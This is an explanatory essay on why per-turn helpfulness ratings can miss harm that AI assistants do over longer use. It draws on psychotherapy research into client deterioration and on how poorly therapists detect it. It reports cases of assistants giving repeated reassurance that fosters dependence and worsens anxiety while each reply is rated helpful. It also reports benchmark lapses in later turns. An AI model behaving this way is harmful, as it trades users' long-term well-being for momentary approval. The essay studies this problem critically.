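# How assistants can harm users while being rated helpful turn by turn

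## Ratings of single answers, and treatments that leave people worse

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT for code and homework, and also for help with relationships, hard decisions and worries that last for weeks. Developers mostly judge an assistant one answer at a time, but harm to the user may build up over a much longer period without showing in any single answer. A user can therefore find every reply helpful and still end up worse off than before the first one. Psychotherapy also consists largely of talk, and its researchers have worked on a similar problem since the middle of the twentieth century.

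A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A per-turn rating is a judgement of a single reply, made without knowledge of what happens to the user later. Users give such ratings when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Companies also pay people to compare replies to the same message and pick the better one, and use those choices in training. The judge can also be another language model working from written criteria. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper in favour of assistants that serve long-term well-being, describes today's standard of success as "whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn".

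A good first reply is weak evidence about later ones. The main test in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour by AI systems, scores only the opening reply of a conversation. A follow-up test let each model continue for three more exchanges. In 45.9% of the cases with a clean opening reply, the model broke the relevant requirement during those exchanges. Rating the later replies too would catch these lapses, since at least one of those replies is itself faulty, but it is harder to know what to do when every reply passes.

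In an invented case, a nurse comes home from a late shift afraid that she gave a patient the wrong dose. She tells an assistant about the evening, and it points out that, by her own account, a colleague countersigned the dose and the patient was well at handover. The reply is accurate and kind. She feels better and gives it a thumbs-up. The next night she asks about a different patient and gets an equally sensible answer. Two months later she is asking five or six times a night, sleeping badly, and unable to trust her memory of a shift until she has checked it with the assistant. A careful reader could review each reply separately and find nothing to object to.

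A clinical case report comes fairly close to this. Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a woman in her mid-20s with an anxiety disorder and depression who began using ChatGPT for work emails. Over about two years, she also came to ask it what a partner's messages meant, whether her own sounded aggressive, and whether a graduate school should have replied by now. She felt more confident in the short term but lost confidence in her own judgement in the long term. She told the program not to sugarcoat its answers, then asked whether it was just saying that. Armstrong used no standardised measure and does not claim that the program caused the change.

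Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) suggest a plausible mechanism in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*. Reassurance ends a doubt before the person can learn that the feared event does not happen, so the fear and the need to ask persist. Relatives who keep answering the same question eventually tire of it or push back, while a chatbot can go on indefinitely. Zaboski and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI interferes with learning in this way.

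Judging the nurse's case requires looking at a trajectory, which is the course of a whole conversation or of a user's many conversations. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, say a trajectory includes the timing of the exchanges, the ways the system adapts to the user, and changes in the user's experience or behaviour, so a chat log records only part of it. They also warn against treating repetition as harm. Someone who returns to an assistant every night may be learning a language or getting useful support through a bad month. To call a trajectory harmful, an evaluator has to name a specific bad outcome and show how it relates to the use of the assistant.

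### Deterioration, harm, lack of benefit and discomfort

If the nurse fills in an anxiety questionnaire in January and again in March, and the March score is worse, she has deteriorated. Deterioration means that a person's measured state became worse between the start and a later point, whatever the cause. Her ward may have lost staff in February, or she may already have been becoming more anxious when she typed her first question. Iatrogenic harm is worsening caused by the help itself. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* (Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues, 2019) takes the same distinction from the psychotherapy researchers Wampold and Imel. On that account, anyone who alleges harm must show that the treatment caused the worsening, rather than the natural course of the illness, events in the client's life or errors of measurement.

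A person has deteriorated if she is worse off than she was before. She has been harmed if she is worse off than she would have been without the help, which nobody can observe. A client who goes from 60 to 70 on a distress scale, where higher is worse, has deteriorated, but the treatment helped her if she would have reached 80 without it. A client who goes from 60 to 50 looks like a success, but the treatment harmed him if he would have recovered to 40 without it. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues credit this argument to Dimidjian and Hollon, who count slowing a natural recovery as unhelpful or even harmful. The question is not settled. In *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments*, Barlow (2010) complains that the American Psychological Association's criteria for treatment guidelines called for evidence on negative effects without making clear what would count as one, and he asks whether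 improving less than an untreated group should.

When a single client gets worse, it is probably impossible to tell whether the treatment, the disorder or life events caused the harm, according to Duggan, Parry and colleagues (2014) in *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*. A randomised trial can identify the likely cause for groups, because it includes a comparison group of similar people whose outcomes show what would have happened without the treatment. If more people get worse in the treated group, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the treatment is the likely reason.

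Treatment that leaves a client's condition about the same can still have bad consequences. *In the Absence of Effects* (Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring, 2019) found that 567 of 2,118 patients given cognitive behaviour therapy over the internet, or 26.8%, did not change by more than the measure's random error could explain. Those patients spent time on the treatment, and some of them might have found a better one in the meantime. Therapists surveyed in Sweden for *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Bystedt, Rozental and colleagues, 2014) said that a client may also conclude from a failed treatment that the fault is her own, or that nobody can help. Still, counting failures to help together with injuries will make any treatment look more dangerous than it is.

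Some treatments cause discomfort that passes. In exposure therapy, a standard treatment for phobias and obsessive-compulsive disorder, clients deliberately face what they fear, and their anxiety usually rises before it falls. Many of the clinicians whom Bystedt and colleagues surveyed saw this as unavoidable, but added that unprepared clients may quit at the worst moment. One patient in *Understanding stakeholder views on dialectical behavior therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* compared treatment to a "wound that opens up to heal better". Duggan and colleagues exclude temporary discomfort by defining harm as *sustained* deterioration, but this doesn't settle how long deterioration must last to count. A rise in symptoms during therapy may also be unrelated to the therapy. *Trajectories of posttraumatic stress symptoms during and after Narrative Exposure Therapy*, a study of refugees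 who recounted traumatic events in treatment, found such increases in only a small minority. The increases seemed temporary, and there was no evidence that the recounting had caused them.

Passing discomfort affects per-turn ratings a good deal. A therapist using exposure with the nurse would probably decline to answer her nightly question, and her evening would probably be worse. If she rated only that evening, she would give the therapist a low rating and the assistant a high one.

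Låver, McAleavey and colleagues (2026), in *Deterioration in mental health*, note that some studies use "deterioration" and "negative outcome" as synonyms, while others treat deterioration as one kind of negative outcome. They add that a worse score can mean that a client has become more aware of a problem they already had.

### From Eysenck to Bergin

Psychotherapists came to the question of harm through an argument about whether therapy worked at all. In *The Effects of Psychotherapy* (1952), the psychologist Hans Eysenck reviewed 19 studies covering more than 7,000 patients with what psychiatrists then called neuroses, mostly anxiety, depression and related complaints. He reported that 44% of patients in psychoanalysis improved, compared with 64% of those in eclectic therapy, which mixes methods from several schools.

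No study had a proper untreated group, so he compared these figures with two substitutes. One was the record of New York state hospitals, which discharged 72% of their neurotic patients as recovered or improved after mainly custodial care. The other was a set of 500 disability claims at an insurance company. The claimants' family doctors had given them sedatives, tonics and reassurance, and 72% had recovered within two years. On these numbers, people who had more psychotherapy did worse.

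Eysenck concluded only that the figures failed to show that therapy worked, not that it was useless. He conceded that he had counted patients who broke off psychoanalysis as failures, and that among those who finished, the success rate was about 66%. He could not establish that the groups were equally ill, or that the hospitals and the analysts meant the same thing by "improved". He also expected resistance from therapists, because of their "strong feeling of usefulness and therapeutic success". That feeling partly shaped his data, because in most of these studies the only measure of a patient's progress was the physician's report.

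The paper drew attention well beyond the profession, and Wampold (2013) recalls that *The New York Times* ran an extensive article on Eysenck's work in 1962. Later research contradicted his main claim. Looking back after half a century in *Outcome in Psychotherapy*, Lambert judges that Eysenck overstated his case and inflated the rate at which untreated people recover. Lambert puts the success rate at about 67% for treated people and 33% for untreated people over the same period. Therapy works on average, and any account of its harms has to acknowledge that.

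But Eysenck was asking about averages, and his table had no separate category for patients who got worse. Its lowest category combined patients who had not improved, had died or had stopped coming, so someone who left therapy worse than they arrived would have been counted with someone who left because they were moving away.

Barlow describes how, in 1966, the American psychologist Allen Bergin re-examined seven studies in which treated and untreated groups had changed by about the same amount on average, the kind of result that seemed to support Eysenck. Bergin looked at the spread of the changes as well as the average. Untreated people mostly improved a little and clustered around the mean, while treated people ranged from marked improvement to marked deterioration.

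An invented example shows how the averages hid this. Ten untreated people each improve by 2 points. Of ten treated people, five improve by 8 and five get worse by 4. Both groups improve by 2 points on average, so a researcher who compares only the averages will report that the treatment had no effect, when it had large effects in opposite directions. Whenever two groups are alike at the start, a wider spread among the treated afterward means that the treatment affected people differently. If those differing effects average out to zero, some of them must be negative.

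Bergin's finding answered Eysenck, since some clients had gained far more than untreated people did, but it also implied that therapy had made others worse. He called this the deterioration effect. The evidence for it was weaker than the reasoning. Bergin pointed out that the treated and untreated groups in such studies were often badly matched, and that many "untreated" people had found help elsewhere. Researchers at the time had no specific statistical test for a difference in spread, and nobody could go back to find out which clients had deteriorated or why. According to Bystedt and colleagues, the critics May and Rachman objected that it was hard to prove that therapy had caused the decline. Still, the pattern had appeared in seven unrelated studies, and by 1971 Bergin could list 30 in which some clients deteriorated more than people in the comparison groups did.

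Barlow says that the evidence of improvement drew attention away from the evidence of deterioration, and that large clinical trials in later decades kept reporting averages and success rates. Duggan and colleagues examined trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health Research and found that none of the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event. Researchers now agree that some clients finish therapy worse off than they began. Lambert estimates that this happens to 5% to 10% of adults in clinical trials.

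Barlow also remembers his first psychotherapy course, in 1965. The instructor began with client-centred therapy, in which the therapist mainly listens, accepts and reflects back what the client says, reasoning that beginners were less likely to hurt anyone with it. But some of Bergin's early data suggested that this approach might make some clients worse, and it was the only approach with such evidence.

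Therapy is a useful comparison for AI assistants because much of the help consists of conversation between two parties. They meet repeatedly, often for months, so an effect too small to notice in one session has time to grow. The people taking part have also usually been the ones to judge whether the therapy was working. However, therapy researchers eventually added outcome measures, which per-turn ratings lack. These repeatedly measure the client's state or functioning, as distinct from satisfaction, which is the client's opinion of the help received.

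Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues studied a man who got worse during a treatment he was highly satisfied with. L., aged 60, completed 30 sessions of cognitive behaviour therapy with a therapist who followed the manual, and they developed a strong working relationship. At the end, his scores for symptoms and for problems with other people were both worse, by more than the random error of either questionnaire could explain. He thought he had got worse because the treatment was ending.

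## How worsening in therapy is measured and how common it is

To count the people who get worse during therapy, researchers need to score each person at two times and decide how large a change counts as worsening. Many use the Outcome Questionnaire (OQ-45), which Michael Lambert and colleagues developed in the United States in the 1990s. Its 45 short statements about the past week cover relationships, symptoms such as worry, and how the person is coping at work, at school or at home. Clients mark how often each statement applies to them, and each answer scores 0 to 4 points. The total ranges from 0 to 180, and higher is worse. The usual American cut-off between the general population and people in treatment is about 63.

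The OQ-45 measures outcomes rather than satisfaction, because its questions are about the client's life and not the therapist. It takes about five minutes, so clients can fill it in before every session, and Lambert's group later used those repeated scores to build statistical alarms.

Suppose the nurse who checks her shifts with an assistant scores 70 in January and 78 in March. She may have gotten worse, or she may have answered on a bad day in March or read a few statements differently the second time. Researchers need a way to decide whether a difference of eight points reflects a real decline.

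### The reliable change index

The psychologist Neil Jacobson and two colleagues proposed the standard rule in 1984, and Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, set out the version that most researchers now use. It assumes that every score is the sum of a true score and a random error. Two numbers determine how large the errors usually are. The standard deviation, s, measures how widely scores differ from person to person. The reliability, r, is the share of the variance (the square of s) that reflects real differences between people. The rest of the variance, 1 − r, is error. The typical error in a single score is therefore:

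SE = s × √(1 − r)

A change score contains two such errors, one from each occasion. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the typical error in a difference is larger by a factor of √2:

S_diff = √2 × s × √(1 − r)

The reliable change index is the person's change divided by that quantity:

RC = (later score − earlier score) / S_diff

The OQ-45 has roughly s = 20 and r = 0.93. The variance is 400, and 7% of it, or 28, is error. A change score includes the error from two measurements, so its error variance is 56, and the square root of 56 is about 7.5. Jacobson and Truax call a change reliable when the index exceeds 1.96 in either direction, because random error alone would produce such a value less than 5% of the time. Multiplying 7.5 by 1.96 gives a threshold of nearly 15 points. The OQ-45's threshold is 14, which the formula gives for a standard deviation of 19. The nurse's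 8 points are below that. If she had gone from 70 to 86, a researcher would have recorded a reliable deterioration.

The 5% covers both improvement and deterioration. Among 1,000 clients whose true state had not changed, about 25 would seem to have reliably improved and about 25, or 2.5%, to have reliably deteriorated. *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) points out that these figures hold only if the errors follow a bell curve and one client's scores do not depend on another's.

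Jacobson's 1984 formula left out the √2. Christensen and Mendoza added it two years later, which *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)* calls a crucial correction. Without it, the threshold in the example drops to about 10 points, and about 8% of unchanged clients seem to deteriorate, which is as high as many of the deterioration rates that researchers report for real clients.

The threshold also depends on r, which researchers estimate in more than one way. Internal consistency is how well a person's answers to the different questions agree on a single occasion. Test-retest reliability is how well people's totals agree when they fill in the questionnaire twice, and it is often lower. Rozental and colleagues used test-retest reliability in their study of therapy over the internet. If r in the example were 0.84 instead of 0.93, the threshold would rise from 15 points to 22. Two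 teams analyzing the same scores could therefore report quite different numbers of people who got worse.

The index keeps researchers from mistaking measurement error for change, but as a result it misses a lot of real change. A client who has truly worsened by 14 points has a 50% chance of crossing a 14-point threshold, since error is as likely to lower her score as to raise it. For a client who has truly worsened by 7 points, the chance is about 16%. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, calls the index "highly insensitive to real changes" and argues that simpler methods lead to wrong conclusions less often. The category "no reliable change" therefore includes people who stayed the same and people who got somewhat better or worse.

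A reliable change may also be too small to matter to the client. Jacobson and Truax therefore count a client as recovered only if the final score is also more typical of healthy people than of people in treatment. In their worked example, on a scale where higher is better, a client rises from 32.5 to 47.5. The index is 3.16, well above the 1.96 threshold. But the average is 40 for people in treatment and 60 for healthy people, so the client is below the midpoint of 50 and has improved without recovering. Researchers who count deterioration usually apply only the change threshold and don't test whether the worsening matters to the client.

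### How many clients get worse

Lambert estimated that 5% to 10% of adults in clinical trials get worse, first in a 2002 paper with Hansen and Forman and again in a 2004 chapter with Ogles. Saxon, Barkham and colleagues (2017) report in *The Contribution of Therapist Effects to Patient Dropout and Deterioration* that Hansen's group also found an average of 8.2% across a range of American treatment settings. Rozental and colleagues cite reviews of trials for depression and anxiety that also found about 5% to 10%, and an analysis of their own that found 5.8% for cognitive behaviour therapy over the internet.

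British figures are often lower. Saxon and colleagues studied 6,405 people who completed therapy with 85 counsellors and clinical psychologists in primary care. The clients filled in the CORE-OM, a 34-question questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, before therapy and at the last session. A change of 5 points counts as reliable. By that standard, 72.2% of the clients improved and 1.0%, or 67 people, deteriorated.

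The 1.0% rate is lower than the 2.5% of unchanged people whom measurement error alone would be expected to make seem worse, because most of these clients had improved a great deal. Their average score fell from 17.8 to 8.9, so for a typical client to be wrongly counted as deteriorated, an error would have to cancel an improvement of nearly 9 points and then add 5 more. Subtracting 2.5 percentage points from a deterioration rate therefore doesn't correct it, because the number of false cases depends on how much clients really changed and falls as more of them improve.

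Dropout probably also makes the 1.0% too low. The 33.8% of the 10,521 people in the wider sample who dropped out never filled in the final questionnaire. Saxon and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who leave early do worse, and they recommend using the score from the last session each client attended. The OQ-45 can provide that score if clients complete it at every session.

Saxon and colleagues also counted how many of the same clients got worse under looser definitions:

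| Worsening on the CORE-OM | Share of clients | Range between therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6.2% | 0–28.6% |
| More than 1 point | 4.5% | 0–15.4% |
| More than 2 points | 3.0% | 0–10.3% |
| More than 3 points | 2.1% | 0–7.7% |
| More than 4 points | 1.5% | 0–7.7% |
| 5 points or more (reliable) | 1.0% | 0–7.1% |

The loosest definition gives a rate six times as high as the strictest. Saxon and colleagues think the threshold for deterioration should be lower than the one for improvement. Many people recover with time, and people tend to seek therapy when they feel worst, so their scores would usually fall somewhat even if the therapy did nothing. A rise of 3 points is therefore more surprising than a drop of the same size, and a therapist would probably want to know about it.

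Surveys of former clients give different figures because they ask people to judge the change themselves. Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021), in *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, screened 5,562 adults in Germany and interviewed 244 who were in therapy or had been in the past six years. Most said therapy had improved their mood, but 13.1% said it had worsened their physical well-being, and the same share said it had worsened their ability to work. More than half, 56.6%, reported at least one negative effect that they blamed on the therapy. The most common was the return of unpleasant memories, which can be a normal part of treatment.

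These answers depend on memory, and among the people who gave an end date, therapy had finished 2.6 years earlier on average. Nobody had measured them at the start of therapy, so the survey can't be used to calculate a rate of reliable deterioration. The wording of the question also matters a good deal. Strauss and colleagues cite a survey in England and Wales that asked 14,587 people about *lasting* bad effects of therapy, and only 5.2% reported any. Only 19% of the people who received that questionnaire returned it, and those who didn't may have had better or worse experiences.

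### Differences between therapists

Saxon and colleagues reported an often-quoted range of deterioration rates among therapists, from 0% to 15.4% of clients. These rates count clients who worsened by more than 1 point. The highest rate of reliable deterioration was 7.1%. Some of the spread is certainly due to chance, because therapists in this analysis had between 13 and 180 clients each, and for a therapist with 13 clients, two who get worse make a rate of 15.4%.

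Saxon and colleagues used a statistical model to separate real differences between therapists from luck. The model accounts for the number of clients each therapist saw and adjusts for the clients' age, employment, initial distress and thoughts of self-harm. After adjustment, differences between therapists explained 10.1% of the variation in who got worse, with a plausible range from 4.9% to 17.8%. Four of the 85 therapists did clearly worse than average. Between 11.8% and 14.9% of their clients worsened by more than 1 point, compared with 4.6% for the 80 therapists in the middle. The four also had somewhat higher rates of reliable deterioration, though these rates were based on very few clients.

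The differences between therapists are some evidence that the help itself plays a part, because it should not matter which therapist a client saw if only illness and life events decided who got worse. But nobody assigned clients to therapists at random, and a therapist known to be good with difficult cases may receive more of them. A weak therapist may also have many clients who get worse because she fails to stop declines that others would have stopped, rather than because she causes them. Clients' circumstances mattered too. The odds of getting worse were 2.7 times as high for unemployed clients as for the rest.

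Clients in this sample did not tend to leave the therapists who made people worse. Therapists with many dropouts had no more deteriorating clients among those who stayed than other therapists had.

### The dispute over depressed young people

Definitions make the largest difference in a disagreement about children and adolescents. In *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021) combined 40 randomised trials with 3,779 participants and estimated that 6% of the young people in therapy reliably deteriorated, compared with 13% in the control groups. In *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, McAleavey (2022) used the same results to argue that the true figures were 19% and 36%, respectively.

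McAleavey started from the percentages that Cuijpers and colleagues had published for therapy, which were 54% reliably improved and 6% reliably deteriorated. If the change scores follow a bell curve, only one curve fits both numbers. Measured in units of S_diff, with negative numbers for improvement, its mean is −2.23 and its standard deviation is 2.70. Part of that spread is measurement error, which by definition has a standard deviation of 1 in these units. Since variances add, McAleavey could take the error out:

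√(2.70² − 1²) ≈ 2.50

The resulting curve for true change has the same mean of −2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.50. 19% of its area is above zero, so by this estimate about one in five young people became more depressed during therapy. The same steps give 36% for the control groups.

The figure rises from 6% to 19% because Cuijpers and colleagues counted only the young people who had worsened by more than 1.96 units, whereas McAleavey counted everyone who had worsened at all. Correcting for measurement error hardly changes the result. On the curve of *observed* change, before any correction, about 20% of the young people in therapy had worsened.

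The 1.96-unit threshold was also unusually high here. The trials used many different questionnaires, so Cuijpers and colleagues assumed a cautious reliability of 0.75 for all of them. With that value, a young person has to worsen by about 1.4 standard deviations to count as reliably worse, so a teenager could become a good deal more depressed and still count as having no reliable change. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 20, the threshold would be 28 points, twice the 14 points used for the OQ-45.

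A threshold of zero has the opposite fault, since it counts teenagers whose worsening is too small for them or their parents to notice. McAleavey defends it by arguing that patients should not become more depressed during treatment. That is a reasonable standard for a treatment, but it makes "one in five" a poor guide to how many become seriously worse. McAleavey's curve suggests that about 12% of the young people in therapy would have truly worsened by more than half a standard deviation, which lies between the two thresholds, and about 5% by more than the threshold of Cuijpers and colleagues.

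These numbers are all estimated from group statistics rather than by following individual patients. Most of the trials had published only averages and standard deviations, so Cuijpers and colleagues set a cut-off based on the average starting score and estimated how many final scores lay beyond it. A patient who started far above the average and improved slightly can still have a final score beyond the cut-off and be counted as worse. The method has predicted response rates (the share of patients whose symptoms fell by half) well in other trials, but that is weaker support for using it to estimate deterioration. McAleavey's figures have the same weakness and also rely on the assumption that a single bell curve fits results pooled from very different trials. McAleavey acknowledges that both sets of numbers depend on strong assumptions.

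Both sides agree that young people in therapy did better than those in the control groups. Deterioration was about half as common with therapy as without it, whichever threshold one uses.

### What a comparison group adds

Some of the 6% of young people who got worse in the therapy groups would have got worse anyway, so 6% is not the share whom therapy harmed. Judging by the control groups, many more would have got worse without treatment. Cuijpers and colleagues estimate that therapists prevent one reliable deterioration for about every 13 young people they treat. For adults, *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018) combined 18 trials and found that the risk of deterioration in therapy was 0.39 times the risk in the control groups. The median rate in the therapy groups was 4%, though it exceeded 10% in some trials.

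The numbers also do not show that therapy harms nobody. If 6 of 100 young people in therapy get worse, compared with 13 of 100 similar people without it, therapy may have protected 7 people and harmed none. Or it may have protected all 13 who would otherwise have got worse and caused 6 others to deteriorate. Both explanations fit the results, so the share of people whom therapy made worse could be anything from 0% to 6%. A larger trial would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty does not come from the sample size. Even the upper limit leaves out anyone who improved less than they would have without therapy.

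When more people get worse with help than without it, a trial also sets a minimum for how many people the help made worse. If 13% got worse with help and 6% without it, and chance could not explain the gap, the help must have made at least 7 in every 100 people worse. Some trials have had results like this, including trials of help that the participants liked.

Bergin's argument from the spread of outcomes isn't enough to establish that modern therapy makes some people worse, because it relied on studies with an average effect of about zero. When the average effect is clearly positive, a wider spread may only mean that therapy helped some people a lot and others a little. In McAleavey's reconstruction, the spread was only slightly wider in the therapy groups than in the control groups, and neither finding shows whether anyone was harmed.

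Even a randomised trial cannot show what therapy did to a particular client, but researchers can get somewhat closer by comparing subgroups defined in advance. If people with panic attacks got worse more often with a treatment than without it, a therapist would have good reason not to offer it to the next person with panic attacks. But it would still be unclear which of the earlier patients the treatment had harmed. Doctors can sometimes test the effect of a fast-acting pill that wears off quickly on one person by giving it, withdrawing it and giving it again. This works badly for therapy because clients keep what they have learned.

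The comparison also depends on what the control group receives. Of the 40 trials with young people, 12 compared therapy with a waiting list, 16 with usual care, and 12 with something else. Those in therapy were 2.2 times as likely to respond as those on a waiting list, but only 1.3 times as likely as those in usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues did not report deterioration separately for each type of control group. Some of the 13% may have got worse partly because they were waiting, for instance by putting off looking for other help. If so, the figure overstates how many would get worse if nobody had offered them anything.

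Most of these trials also measured participants only about two months after the start, so neither group's rate would include harm that took longer to develop.

*Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* found that only 6% of trials comparing therapy with a control group reported deterioration. Those trials defined it differently, which made it impossible to calculate an overall rate. The finding that therapy lowers the risk of deterioration therefore comes from a small part of the evidence, and the other trials may have had better or worse results. Reporting deterioration would take little extra work, since any trial that gives participants a questionnaire before and after treatment already has the necessary scores.

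## Why therapists missed it and statistical alarms caught it

A therapist who realises in the fourth session that a client is getting worse can still change the treatment. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) report that therapists asked about this commonly reply, "I know when my clients are worse". Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005) tested this claim in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*.

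### Therapists against a formula

For three weeks, 20 trainee therapists and 20 experienced ones answered two questions after every session. They predicted whether the client would leave treatment worse off than at the start, and judged whether the client was worse off that day. Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, explains that the therapists knew they were competing with each other and with a statistical formula. They also knew that the researchers would use the OQ-45 questionnaire to identify who had deteriorated, and they knew the cut-off. The researchers reminded them that about 8% of clients were likely to get worse. The therapists did not see their clients' scores.

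The therapists made predictions for 550 clients, of whom 40 finished treatment at least 14 points worse. (Lambert has elsewhere put the rate at 7.6%, which would be 42 clients.) They expected only three clients to deteriorate and were right about one. A trainee made that correct prediction. The experienced therapists identified none of the clients who got worse, but one correct prediction is too few to compare the two groups.

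They answered the second question better. Lambert reports in *Presidential address* that the therapists correctly recognised 16 clients as worse than at the start. Since they predicted a bad ending for only three clients, they must have expected at least 13 of those 16 to recover. So part of the failure was optimism about declines they had already seen. Lambert's later data suggest that this optimism was usually mistaken, because few clients get reliably worse before they get better. Therapists also overlooked declines. They apparently judged that nearly 40% of the clients who were reporting more symptoms than at the start had improved.

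Predicting so few deteriorations was reasonable if the aim was to be right as often as possible. Someone who predicted none would have been right about 510 of the 550 clients, or 93%, and the therapists were right about 509. The formula's overall accuracy is lower, about 80% according to Lambert, because it flags many clients who turn out fine. But overall accuracy is a poor standard for an event this rare, since a forecaster can reach 93% without identifying anyone in trouble.

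The formula also had an advantage because it used a client's early OQ-45 scores to predict the final OQ-45 score, while the therapists had only the conversation. Lambert counts the use of one questionnaire for both purposes as a limitation. The study therefore can't show that a formula predicts better than a therapist who has the same scores. It does show that therapists who relied on conversation alone, as most therapists do, missed nearly every client who ended up worse.

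Therapists can judge outcomes to some extent. In *Naturalistic Examination of a Training Clinic*, Waltman, Rex and Williams compared therapists' opinions of whether treatment had worked with OQ-45 scores for 144 clients. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect agreement), those opinions had an association of 0.32 with reliable change and 0.56 with clinically significant change, a stricter standard. But these therapists were judging the results of treatment, which is probably easier than predicting that it will fail.

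### How many the formula caught

Published figures for the formula's success range from 77% to 100%, partly because they refer to different clients and different points in treatment. Hannan and colleagues report in their abstract that formal monitoring identified 100% of the clients who had deteriorated by the end of treatment, and 85% of them by the third session. de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz (2022), in *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, describe two samples in the 2005 paper, the group of 550 clients and another of 492. In the second sample, 36 clients deteriorated, and the formula had identified 86% of them by the third session.

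Lambert, Whipple and colleagues (2002) had already reported the same figures, 100% and 85%, three years earlier, so the figures probably come from the sample of 492 and not from the comparison with the therapists.

The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because, by the last session, the formula uses almost the same information that defines deterioration. A client who is then 14 points worse than at the start will nearly always be far above the expected score. The figure for the third session is more useful because it leaves some time to act, though perhaps not much, since treatment in that sample averaged only 4.4 sessions.

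Lambert has given three different figures for the share of cases the alarms caught among the 550 clients in the contest: 77% in the 2007 address, 90% (36 of 40) in the 2015 article, and 85% in *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (2016). Lambert doesn't explain the differences, and the 85% may have come from the other sample. Even 77% would mean the alarms caught about 31 of the 40 clients, while the therapists caught one.

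A formula tends to look more accurate on the data used to build it than on new data. Warren, Nelson and Burlingame avoided this problem in *Identifying youth at risk for treatment* (2009), a study of 363 children and adolescents. They built a similar warning system from half of the sample and tested it on the other half, where it caught 71% of the treatment failures.

### What therapists wrote in their notes

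Hatfield and colleagues studied ordinary practice, where nobody asked therapists to make predictions. At a large university counselling centre in the American Midwest, clients filled in the OQ-45 before every session. The therapists scored the forms themselves, often after the session, and no system warned them about bad results.

Of the 4,253 clients with at least two scores, 386 had started in the range typical of people in treatment and later scored at least 14 points worse. The researchers drew a random sample of these clients and kept the 70 who had seen the same therapist both times and whose decline had appeared within ten sessions. They then read the therapist's note on the session in which each client's score showed the decline.

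In 15 of the 70 notes (21%), the therapist wrote that the client was worse or had reported being worse. Six notes recorded no change and two recorded an improvement. Another six contained the OQ-45 score without comment on progress, and 41 did not mention progress.

The researchers searched for cases that should have been easier to spot, where a client's score had risen by at least 30 points from one session to the next. That is more than twice the threshold for reliable change. Therapists recorded the worsening in 13 of 41 such cases (32%).

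Hatfield and colleagues caution that a therapist may notice a decline and not write it down. They assumed that therapists generally followed good practice and recorded it, and argued that a few exceptions would not change the conclusion much. There may be more than a few exceptions, since only eight of the 70 notes contradicted the scores, and the 41 that didn't mention progress could simply be brief. If the therapists had noticed the decline in half of those 41 cases, the true detection rate would be about 50%. The lead researcher also knew that every client's score had worsened when classifying the notes. The 21% detection rate is best read as a minimum, but a therapist who notices a decline and leaves it out of the notes may not remember it a month later.

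Of the 21 notes that recorded the decline or the score, only one mentioned exploring the decline with the client, and five recorded a decision to carry on as before. In a separate survey, Hatfield and colleagues asked psychologists how they knew that a client was getting worse. Of the 36 who gave usable answers, 32 mentioned worsening symptoms, a sign that the counselling centre's therapists had often left out of their notes. Only four mentioned a rating scale. The researchers had mailed 300 surveys, so those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject.

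### Why therapists missed it

Most therapists have no exact record of how a client was doing at the start. To notice a decline in the fifth session, they have to compare what they hear with a memory that is one or two months old, usually after many sessions with other clients. Hatfield and colleagues suggest that this may be nearly impossible. Their 30-point cases partly tested the idea, because the therapist had to think back only to the previous session. Detection was higher, at 32% instead of 21%, but the samples were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Therapists still missed about two-thirds of the 30-point cases, so poor memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

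Therapists also have to attend to whatever the client brings up that day, which may not be what has gotten worse. A client who talks for an hour about an argument with her sister may not mention that she has stopped sleeping. Asking about every area of her life each week would leave little time for treatment. Clients hide things as well. Lambert cites work by Hill and colleagues, who played clients recordings of their own sessions and found that the clients had deliberately hidden negative reactions. One patient interviewed by de Wilde Brand and colleagues had injured himself but never raised it in therapy. His therapist learned of it from a routine assessment. This makes the explanation plausible, but none of this research varied what therapists paid attention to and measured how many declines they then caught.

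Each therapist also has few clients who deteriorate. The 40 therapists in the contest had about 14 clients each, and on average one of the 14 would end up worse. Hannan and colleagues tested whether therapists don't know how often this happens by reminding them that the rate was 8%. If that were the problem, the reminder should have led them to name about 44 clients, but they named three. They may have accepted the figure as true of therapy in general without applying it to their own clients.

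A therapist seldom hears what happens to clients who leave. A client who quits because therapy is making her miserable may just cancel an appointment, and so may one who quits because she feels better. Therapists have some reason to assume that a client left because she felt better, since Lambert finds that clients tend to leave at about the time they improve. But without news of the failures, a therapist can make the same mistake for decades without finding out. This may explain why long experience did not seem to help in the contest, though the contest had too few correct predictions to confirm it.

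Many therapists also have a high opinion of their own results. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, surveyed 129 psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors, social workers and family therapists in private practice. They asked them to compare their skill with that of colleagues with similar credentials. The average answer was the 80th percentile, meaning better than 80% of colleagues. A quarter placed themselves at the 90th percentile or higher, and none below the 50th.

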